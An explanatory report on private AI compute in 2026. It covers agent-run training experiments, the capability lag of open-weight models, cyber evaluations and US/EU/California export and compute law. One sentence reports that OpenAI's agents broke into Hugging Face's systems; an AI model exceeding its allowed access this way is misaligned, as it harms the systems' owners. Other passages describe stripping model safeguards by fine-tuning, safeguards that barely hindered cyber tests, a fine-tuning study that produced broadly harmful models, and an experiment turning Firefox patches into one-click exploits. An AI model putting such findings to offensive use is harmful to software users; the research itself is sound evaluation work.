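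The first run, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By February 2025 the record was 3 minutes, and the model needed 0.73 billion training tokens instead of 10 billion. Almost all of the speedup therefore came from learning more from each token rather than processing tokens faster. In June 2026, Wang (2026) announced that a group that uses AI to improve AI had achieved a time of 77.34 seconds, beating the previous best of 79.7 seconds.

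At $24 an hour for the node, 77 seconds of training cost about 52 cents. In early 2025 the software took around five minutes to compile before its first run, which would cost about $2, more than the training now does. Entrants also have to submit enough runs to show that their result is unlikely to be due to chance.

Jordan accepts that some of the tricks probably won't work on larger models, but he cites a version from October 2024, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, as evidence that others do. It matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's earlier method. Muon, a method for adjusting parameters, was developed for these speed-runs, and Moonshot AI used a variant of it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

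### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an AI agent runs the experiments. According to VentureBeat, the agent repeatedly reads a training script, changes something and trains a small model for five minutes, typically on one GPU. It then measures the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. The agent keeps the change if the loss has fallen and undoes it otherwise.

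One overnight session completed 126 experiments and lowered the loss by about 3%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697. At five minutes each, those experiments would cost about $32 on an H100 at $3 an hour, plus the fees for the agent.

Karpathy then left an agent working on a 12-layer model for two days. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Applied to the 24-layer model, these cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a reduction of 11%. For the 1.65-hour record, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speed-run. Some of the improvements were new components in the model's design.

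Critics on Hacker News said that most of the changes were ordinary tuning, which older automatic methods could do faster. Karpathy replied that the agent can rewrite any part of the code, and the later record supports him to some extent. Another objection is that five-minute runs favour changes that help early in training and may hurt later. Those 20 changes carried over to a model that trains for nearly two hours, which is fairly good evidence against this, at least for them.

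Some also suspected that the agent was fitting its changes to one model, dataset and type of hardware. The changes raised the average CORE score from 0.2571 to 0.2690, even though the model trained on less text, so they helped on tests the agent had not been optimising for. But the dataset and hardware stayed the same, and the larger model was still tiny by current standards.

Running more GPUs at once saves time but not necessarily money. A Hacker News commenter calculated that an agent with 16 GPUs took an eighth as long as an agent with one GPU to reach the same result, and so used twice as many GPU-hours. A single GPU is therefore cheaper for someone who can wait.

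Other groups have tested agents in similar conditions:

- *AutoScientists (2026)* gave a team of agents a single H100 and the same five-minute limit. They kept seven changes from about 75 experiments. Some made each training step faster, while others enlarged the model or improved each step.
- Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents competing in a version of the speed-run that counts training steps. They made about 10,000 runs and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.
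- *NanoGPT-Bench* reportedly found that agents recovered only 9.3% of the progress that people had made on the speed-run, mostly by tuning settings.

The Prime Intellect experiment was too expensive for most individuals. It used about 14,000 hours on H200s, which would cost about $64,000 at the September price of $4.56 an hour that 정 reports. The agents relied heavily on ideas people had published. When the company required them to propose something new, none of their ideas improved on the baseline. Staff intervened about 100 times, and one agent repeatedly stopped to wait for instructions.

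### Turning money into FLOP

The amount of training that a budget buys follows from the rent and the speed of the chip:

FLOP = budget ÷ price per GPU-hour × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × share of peak reached

An H100 module at $3 an hour, running at 40% of its peak of 989 TFLOPS, performs about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. A node of eight running for 30 days uses 5,760 GPU-hours, costs $17,280 and performs about 8.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

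| Cost at $3 per GPU-hour | GPU-hours | FLOP | What it could train |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 3.4 | 4.8 × 10^18 | Full fine-tune of 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens |
| $91 | 30 | 4.3 × 10^19 | nanochat's January model |
| $1,000 | 333 | 4.7 × 10^20 | 2 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens |
| $17,280 | 5,760 | 8.2 × 10^21 | 8 billion parameters on 170 billion tokens |
| $1.5 million | 506,000 | 7.2 × 10^23 | Llama 3.1 8B from scratch |
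| $1.05 billion | 351 million | 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4, by Epoch AI's estimate |

The $1,000 and $17,280 rows use about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computing. For a model that is cheaper to run, the month's computing could instead be used to train 1.4 billion parameters on nearly a trillion tokens. None of these runs would use nearly as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B.

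The month would cost about $15,800 at the October price for completed rentals and $35,500 at CoreWeave's listed rate, assuming nothing goes wrong for 30 days. The total is below the thresholds that current laws set for training runs.

As of September 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the largest published estimate of training compute of any model. One H100 running at 40% of its peak would need about 40,000 years to do the same computation, and a private node of eight would need about 5,000. More recent models have probably used more compute. A private person could get closer only by pooling many machines over the internet or by starting from weights that someone else has trained.

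### Research on one card or one node

Most private research starts from existing weights. The agents in *RSI-Master (2026)* had 12 hours and one H100 to improve Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. At $3 an hour, the GPU time for each attempt costs $36. The agents could also call larger models through paid services, which adds to the cost.

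A larger budget can produce a model as good as the developer's own. In *Athanor (2026)*, four agents worked on the same Qwen model for 104 hours using public data. They raised its average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for Alibaba's own instruct version. On tests the agents had not trained for, their model scored 48.2 and Alibaba's scored 47.9. The project cost about $12,000 for GPUs and agents, less than the month on a node. The agents mostly combined known methods, and were limited more by their narrow range of ideas than by the hardware.

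These results cover only the last stage of development. Alibaba had already paid for the original training, which is by far the larger expense. The Athanor method also needs tasks that a computer can score, so it is less suited to teaching good judgement or a pleasant writing style.

Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, often needs even less. Saving the internal values of one layer of Llama 3.1 8B for a million tokens takes about 8 GB, so one card can hold both the model and a useful sample. In 2025 Anthropic and its research fellows released tools for tracing how a model reaches an answer, and these work on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 5 GB of weights. A developer at Nvidia wrote on Hacker News that he was using an agent to improve sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal values into parts that are easier to interpret. He was using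 several GPUs, but smaller autoencoders fit on one.

Some safety experiments are equally small. In 2025 Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models on narrow sets of bad advice, for example about medicine, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. This happened even in a model with half a billion parameters, and in a 14-billion-parameter model, which takes only 28 GB at 16 bits, trained with the smallest possible LoRA. Other researchers can therefore repeat the experiment cheaply and examine what changed inside the model.

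Such work can't establish whether the same thing happens in a frontier model. Settings found at one model size sometimes fail even at a slightly larger one. Karpathy had tuned the number of tokens per step on a 12-layer model, but the 26-layer model worked better with twice as many. A frontier run uses about ten million times as much compute as nanochat, and nobody can test at that scale on a private budget.

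A researcher with a single node also cannot find out how a large model acquired an ability or an unwanted behaviour during its original training, because that would mean repeating the training with different data. Nor can they reproduce the long reinforcement-learning runs that the largest companies now use, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. But they can still rent a node for a few hours and study a finished open-weight model far larger than any they could train for the same money.

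## How capable the models are that private hardware can run

In December 2026 the best open-weight models were about as good as the best closed models of three to six months earlier. Developers offer closed models only as a service and don't release the weights. The strongest open-weight models need at least a whole node. Open-weight models that fit on a single card are roughly a year behind.

### One card, two cards and one node

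A machine's capability can be judged by finding the strongest open-weight models that fit in its memory and when a closed model first did equally well. This requires a single score for models of every size, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI published a large table of results in May 2026, when the leading closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4.

The table below uses those results. Its second column is more recent, and the small and medium models in that column come from *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* and *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*, two rankings by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

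| Hardware | Strong models in December 2026 | Model scored in May 2026 | ECI | Closed model with a higher score | Lag on 28 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 32 GB gaming card | Qwen3.8 27B, Nanbeige4.3-33B | Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 144.9 | o3, April 2025 | 13 months |
| Two H100s | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, Ling-3.0-flash-VL | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 145.8 | o3, April 2025 | 13 months |
| Eight MI300Xs | Ergo | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6 months |

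In names such as 35B-A3B, the first number is the total parameters and the second is the active parameters, both in billions. 4-bit copies of the three scored models take up about 21, 141 and 600 GB. Epoch AI tested the two Qwen 3.5 models as online services, so a 4-bit copy at home may do slightly worse.

A second card adds little, since the two-card model scores only one point more than the one-card model, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Two MI300Xs have room for the larger Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B, but it scores only 146.1. The model that runs on a node scores almost seven points more than the one-card model. Size alone is a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is over three times as large as the one-card Qwen model, but it came out six months earlier and scores 140.8. For someone with one card, it makes sense to look for a newer model before buying another card.

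### How far open models are behind closed ones

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level with the leading model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

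That test is lenient, and the lag grows to six months if the open model's central estimate has to be higher. The average gap in score was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the frontier gains 8 points in about seven months. Six months is therefore more realistic for a user who wants a model that fully matches today's best closed one.

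*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent estimate, using a different index from Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it looks for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

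Ergo's 4-bit version fits on a node of eight MI300Xs, so the lag on such a node was still about six months at the end of the year. The lag could be as short as three months if the node can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model's files would have to fit in the roughly 1,380 GB of memory that the node can use.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. Raschka's figures for other models at launch range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Ergo. An average over all days, like Epoch AI's, also counts the long periods between releases, when the lag grows.

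Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. It also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. This projection is unreliable, since a few new releases can change either trend and Mozilla campaigns for open software.

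Most of these figures probably make open models look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on the public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models lagged by about seven months on the organisation's own test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, so outsiders cannot include them in comparisons. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its main index so that developers cannot train on most of the test.

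### The lag on cyberattacks

A model's lag on one dangerous skill can differ from its lag on a general index. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber skills. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

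The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that had never been among the best at this. Open models may therefore be weaker at long jobs than at short ones. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks, because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders.

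AISI warns that its results give no information about other abilities. They also don't show that open models will soon match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Later tests support that caution. In October, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its cyber index. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. CAISI had concluded much the same about GLM-5.2, which it thought was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it was released. The tests differ too much to prove that the gap has widened again since July, but nothing in them suggests that it is about to close.

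### Why one card is further behind

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a single top gaming card trailed the best closed models by 6 to 12 months. It considered models of up to about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It fitted one trend line to the best of these models and another to the best models of any kind, and measured the gap between the two.

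| Test | What it measures | Average lag of one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

The lag is longest when people compare the models' answers. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than most of these figures suggest.

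Epoch AI has not published an update, but evidence from 2026 gives a similar range. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* reports that in April, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B scores comparable to GPT-5's. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so Gemma 4 was about eight months behind it. The one-card model in the first table was 10 months behind at release and 13 months by late May.

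Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, is less optimistic and expects that in roughly 18 months a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was already some months behind the closed frontier, so this implies a total lag of nearly two years. This is one speaker's forecast, but it concerns a model built for long coding jobs, on which small models do worse than on exam questions.

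The extra delay has several causes. A small model has fewer parameters in which to store facts, and better training makes up for only part of this. Developers often train small models on the answers of a larger one, so the larger one has to exist first. The small model also shares the card's memory with the KV cache. Epoch AI's limit of 40 billion parameters is based on 8,000 tokens of text and a cache of 6.6 GiB. A model that reasons for 20,000 tokens would need a cache of about 15 GiB, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. Newer models with smaller caches leave more room.

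### Two effects of efficiency

Chips and training methods improve every year, so the same money buys a more capable model. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in 2023 that this has two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of ability. The performance effect is that the developers with the most compute use the same improvements to reach a higher level. These developers should therefore discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and have some time to prepare before others catch up.

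The data from 2025 and 2026 fit both halves of the argument. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, with an ECI of 142.7, nobody outside the company could run it. By February 2026, 14 months later, the access effect meant that a gaming card could run Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which scores 144.9. Epoch AI also reports that the price of using models online has fallen greatly, which gives access to people who own no suitable hardware.

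Over the same 14 months, the top score among closed models rose by about 14 points, to 156.6. Models that the gaming card could run had caught up with o1 but were still almost 12 points behind the best closed model. The lag of the best open models has not shrunk either. Epoch AI put it at an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026.

But efficiency explains only part of what private users have gained. Companies also paid to train these models and then gave the weights away, often within weeks or months of finishing them. The nanochat records show how fast access spreads without released weights. The cost of training a model like GPT-2 took seven years to fall about a thousandfold. A lag of a few months therefore depends on companies continuing to publish their weights, and it could grow quickly if they stopped.

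Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to run safety tests because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The improvement came solely from fine-tuning GLM-5.2. A developer can therefore increase a dangerous ability without paying to train a new model from scratch, which weakens the idea that only the largest training budgets produce such abilities.

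### What a private user still lacks

A private user whose model scores well can still have less capacity than a laboratory, because capacity also depends on how many agents the hardware can run at once. Agents are models that work through a job in many steps and use other programs. Many tasks now go to them, and several can work on one problem in parallel.

Eight MI300Xs can hold the 4-bit DeepSeek-V3 with about 980 GB left for caches. An agent with 100,000 tokens of text needs a 7 GB cache, so the node has room for about 140 such agents if it stores each cache only once. Generating one token for every agent then means reading nearly 1,400 GB from memory. At half the theoretical memory speed, each agent would write about 15 tokens a second and take 22 minutes to write 20,000 tokens of reasoning, or less if fewer agents were running.

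OpenAI has an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about 160,000 times the computing power of that node. With a tenth of them, it could run over two million similar agents at once. It could also give a hard problem to 5,000 agents at once and keep the best answer. The private node would need about 13 hours to make 5,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens each.

Paid services combine a model with web search, a safe place to run code and a program that keeps an agent on course over a long job. Free versions of most of these tools exist, but the user has to connect and maintain them. Laboratories can also learn from how people use their services and from training tasks that they never publish. This private data is harder to replace because nobody else can download it.

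Developers offer some closed models only to customers they have checked. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, for verified organisations only. OpenAI similarly restricts GPT-6 Cyber. For a private user without such approval, an open model may be more useful for requests that the available closed models refuse, even if it is less capable.

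### The case that wide access raises the risk of misuse

Anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. The developer also can't watch how people use a downloaded model, ban a customer or withdraw the model after discovering a danger. AISI therefore describes the misuse risk from releasing a dangerous model as persistent and irreversible.

Users hardly need to remove the safeguards from current models. AISI says safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 found that the model helped with offensive cyber operations and developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw).

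The most concrete evidence is an experiment Epoch AI published in October 2026. Developers of the Firefox browser publish the code of a security fix before all users have received the update, and the fix reveals where the flaw is. The researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from the victim. A small criminal group, or one person with some savings, could afford this.

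Running the models is also cheap. AISI estimates that one attempt at a long simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, costs $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with the closed models used for comparison. These are prices for online services, so an attacker doesn't need to own a node. Private hardware matters mainly to someone who doesn't want any company to see the requests.

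These tests show what the models can do, but not how often criminals use them or whether those who do would have failed with other tools. The models tested are also far too large for one card, so the results are little guide to what the owner of a single MI210 could do. But if the lag for models that fit on one card stays near a year, such cards will soon run models as capable as those that need a whole node today.

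### The case for defence, research and independence

Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The networking company Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities. A hospital or a bank can run such a model on its own machines without sending its code to anyone.

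Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware group can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos, since the attack worked in the interval before users received a fix that already existed. Better tools for finding flaws don't shorten that interval unless organisations also install updates faster.

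Open models lag closed ones by several months, which can give defenders time to repair flaws before open models can find them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing. AISI makes the same point about its own results and calls the lag a preparation time. But approved customers benefit first, and small organisations may still depend on open models.

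The benefit of releasing weights for research is easier to establish, since many experiments can't be run through a paid service. AISI's transparency team, for example, relies on downloadable weights. Most of this work doesn't require models with the most dangerous abilities, so the benefit to research doesn't by itself justify releasing every model.

Independence matters most to people the large companies serve badly. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa use a small model that runs on a phone without a signal to diagnose diseased cassava plants from photographs. Neither the broadcaster nor the farmers need a model near the frontier. Mozilla also puts the price of the best open model at about 60% of the leading closed model's, which limits what closed providers can charge.

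People who use downloadable models still depend on the developer for the next version. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the full account of the training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires, so nobody else could rebuild those models exactly. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one. A user who wants the strongest downloadable model without depending on a few American firms currently has to rely on a few Chinese ones.

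## Which laws reach a private user

Almost no AI-specific law applies to someone who buys or rents a single accelerator in the United States or the EU and uses it at home. Legal duties start when a chip crosses certain borders, or when someone spends a very large sum on training a model. Laws on fraud, hacking, copyright and personal data apply to an accelerator as they do to any other computer.

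### How to check a case

1. Find out where the person, the seller and the machine are. US export controls depend on the destination country and, for companies, on where the parent company has its headquarters.
2. Establish whether the person is buying or renting. Sending a chip abroad is an export. Renting time on a chip that stays where it is generally isn't, although a rule of November 2026 covers very large amounts.
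3. Estimate the FLOP of any training, using the formula given earlier. The lowest general threshold in the EU is 10^23, and California's is 10^26. Simply running a model doesn't count towards either.
4. Ask whether anyone else will receive the result. The EU's duties for model developers begin when a model goes on the market, so a model that stays on its owner's disk doesn't trigger them.

The original model's licence needs checking separately, because it can be stricter than the law. Meta, for example, withheld some of its image-processing Llama models from people living in the EU.

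### Which accelerators need an export licence

The United States first imposed broad export controls on AI chips in October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), revised them a year later. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences.

The rules classify chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the dense speed in TFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits per operation. An H100 module runs at 989 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is about 15,800. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall into category 3A090.a, which has the tightest controls. Category 3A090.b covers somewhat slower chips and is also based on speed per square millimetre of silicon.

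| Accelerator | TPP | Likely category | Number that add up to 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI210 | 2,900 | 3A090.b | 4,140 |
| MI250X | 6,100 | 3A090.a | 1,960 |
| H100 PCIe | 12,100 | 3A090.a | 990 |
| MI300A | 15,700 | 3A090.a | 760 |
| H100 SXM | 15,800 | 3A090.a | 760 |
| MI300X | 20,900 | 3A090.a | 570 |

These figures come from the speeds on the data sheets. Anyone shipping a card should check the manufacturer's own classification, which both AMD and Nvidia publish. The last column matters for the rule on renting.

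Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send data-centre AI accelerators to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to send the chips anywhere in the world for a company with its headquarters or parent company in China. A new BIS rule, in force since 19 November, extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In those five countries, companies with American headquarters are exempt but private residents are not. The rule also changed the terms for the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an exception there for deals that involve only preapproved organisations.

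Buyers in Germany, Britain, Canada or Japan need no licence for any of the six accelerators. A sale inside the United States needs no licence either.

The exporter is legally responsible for getting a licence, and a private seller can be an exporter. An American who posts a used H100 to a buyer in Singapore is exporting it, and so is someone who takes one there in a suitcase. US controls still apply after a chip has left the country, and they also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so a German who sells an H100 to a buyer in China needs a US licence too. Wilful violations can lead to up to 20 years in prison. Exporting without a licence is probably the most serious legal risk for someone trading second-hand accelerators, since an online auction site may offer a listing to buyers worldwide by default.

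### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have required licences worldwide, with easier terms for close allies, and controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the provision that extends US controls to foreign-made chips anywhere in the world.

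Older guides that sort countries into three tiers are therefore out of date. The rule would hardly have affected individuals even if BIS had enforced it, because outside the arms-embargoed countries it exempted up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient a year, about 1,700 H100s.

### China

The law firm Fenwick explains that a chip in category 3A090.a still needs a licence for China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse applications for China and Macau. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for some chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS gives the H200 and MI325X as examples. All six accelerators in the table are under both limits, though the MI300X is only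 just under the TPP limit.

This change was not meant for private buyers. The exporter has to apply and meet several conditions, including checks on the customer, and no company is likely to do that to sell one card. Even the large legal sales have stopped for now. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Nvidia told investors it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

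BIS has had an exception for 3A090.b chips such as the MI210, under which the exporter only had to notify BIS in advance, but a seller would need to confirm that the exception still applies after the November changes.

### Renting from abroad

For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat cloud computing as an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier guidance that a company providing computing capacity is not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't have bought. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the controls like this.

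Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. The rule counts linked data centres together. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this limit equals about 750 H100s, which agrees with the table. Renting that many at $3 an hour each would cost over $2,200 an hour, so no ordinary private customer will reach the limit alone.

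The limit applies to companies, and nothing in the published summaries extends it to individuals living in China. But it appears to count all of a data centre's affected customers together, so a small Chinese firm renting one card could push a provider over the limit. Some providers may find it simpler to refuse all Chinese customers.

Private customers elsewhere are more likely to encounter the paperwork. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects exporters to keep records of who owns a foreign data centre's customers and how the data centre checks them. If the data centre can't provide this information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. Someone who rents from a provider in Singapore through a one-person company may therefore have to show who owns the company.

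Data centres that already served such companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January. Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million limit and how BIS adds up linked sites to be among the main points of dispute.

### Bills on remote access and chip location

BIS may not have had the power to make the remote-access rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House has passed this bill. It would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled chips if their use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Senate has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the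 new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

The Chip Security Act is closer to becoming law. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (Korea Times, 2026) describes it as a measure against smuggling. *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that the bills before Congress would require location trackers on some chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, wants a tag on any chip that leaves the United States so that officials can tell which country it goes to.

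Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not yet done so on that date. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking machines. Neither would directly affect a private user.

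A location requirement would mainly apply to new chips for export. A private buyer outside the United States might receive a card that reports its location, and could have trouble moving it to another country. Nothing in the published descriptions indicates that American owners would have to add trackers to cards they already have.

### Identity checks by American cloud companies

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. Companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have affected American customers too, because a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone.

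No final rule appears to have followed. The reporting part was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identification part was based on a 2021 order, so the department could in principle revive it.

American providers therefore have no general duty under federal law to check the identity of someone who rents a GPU. They still can't serve people under US sanctions, and most ask for a payment card to protect themselves. The November 2026 rule has partly the same aim, but it works through the supply of chips to foreign data centres and concerns who owns corporate customers.

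### Training-compute thresholds in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on anyone, including an individual, who develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The 10^23 figure is an indication rather than a strict limit, and it isn't in the Act.

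The developer of such a model has to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the weights are available under a free and open licence and the developer doesn't charge for the model, only the copyright policy and the summary are required.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. Releasing the weights does not exempt the developer at this level.

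Most private users modify existing models, so the rule on modification matters more to them. According to the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the FLOP used to train the original. Even then, their duties cover only the modification unless the original model poses systemic risk. If the modifier can't find out how much compute the original training used, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk.

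Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the one-third limit is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The full fine-tuning run on 100 million tokens described earlier takes 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP and would have to be 50,000 times larger to reach that limit.

The Act applies to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the developer charges for them. A hobbyist who uploads a model with no business purpose may therefore have no duties under the Act, however large the model is, though the line between a hobby and a business isn't always clear.

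### California's threshold and the cost of reaching each one

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers people and companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish certain facts about a new model when they release it and report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

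The act defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power for training they do themselves. A private person can therefore fine-tune a very large downloaded model without falling under the act, even if the model's original developer does.

The table converts each threshold for an H100 module running at 40% of its peak and costing $3 an hour.

| Threshold | Where it applies | H100-hours | Cost | Time on a node of eight |
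|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | EU, modifying a model of unknown training compute | 23,000 | $70,000 | 4 months |
| 10^23 FLOP | EU, general-purpose model | 70,000 | $210,000 | 1 year |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU, systemic risk | 7 million | $21 million | 100 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | California | 70 million | $210 million | 1,000 years |

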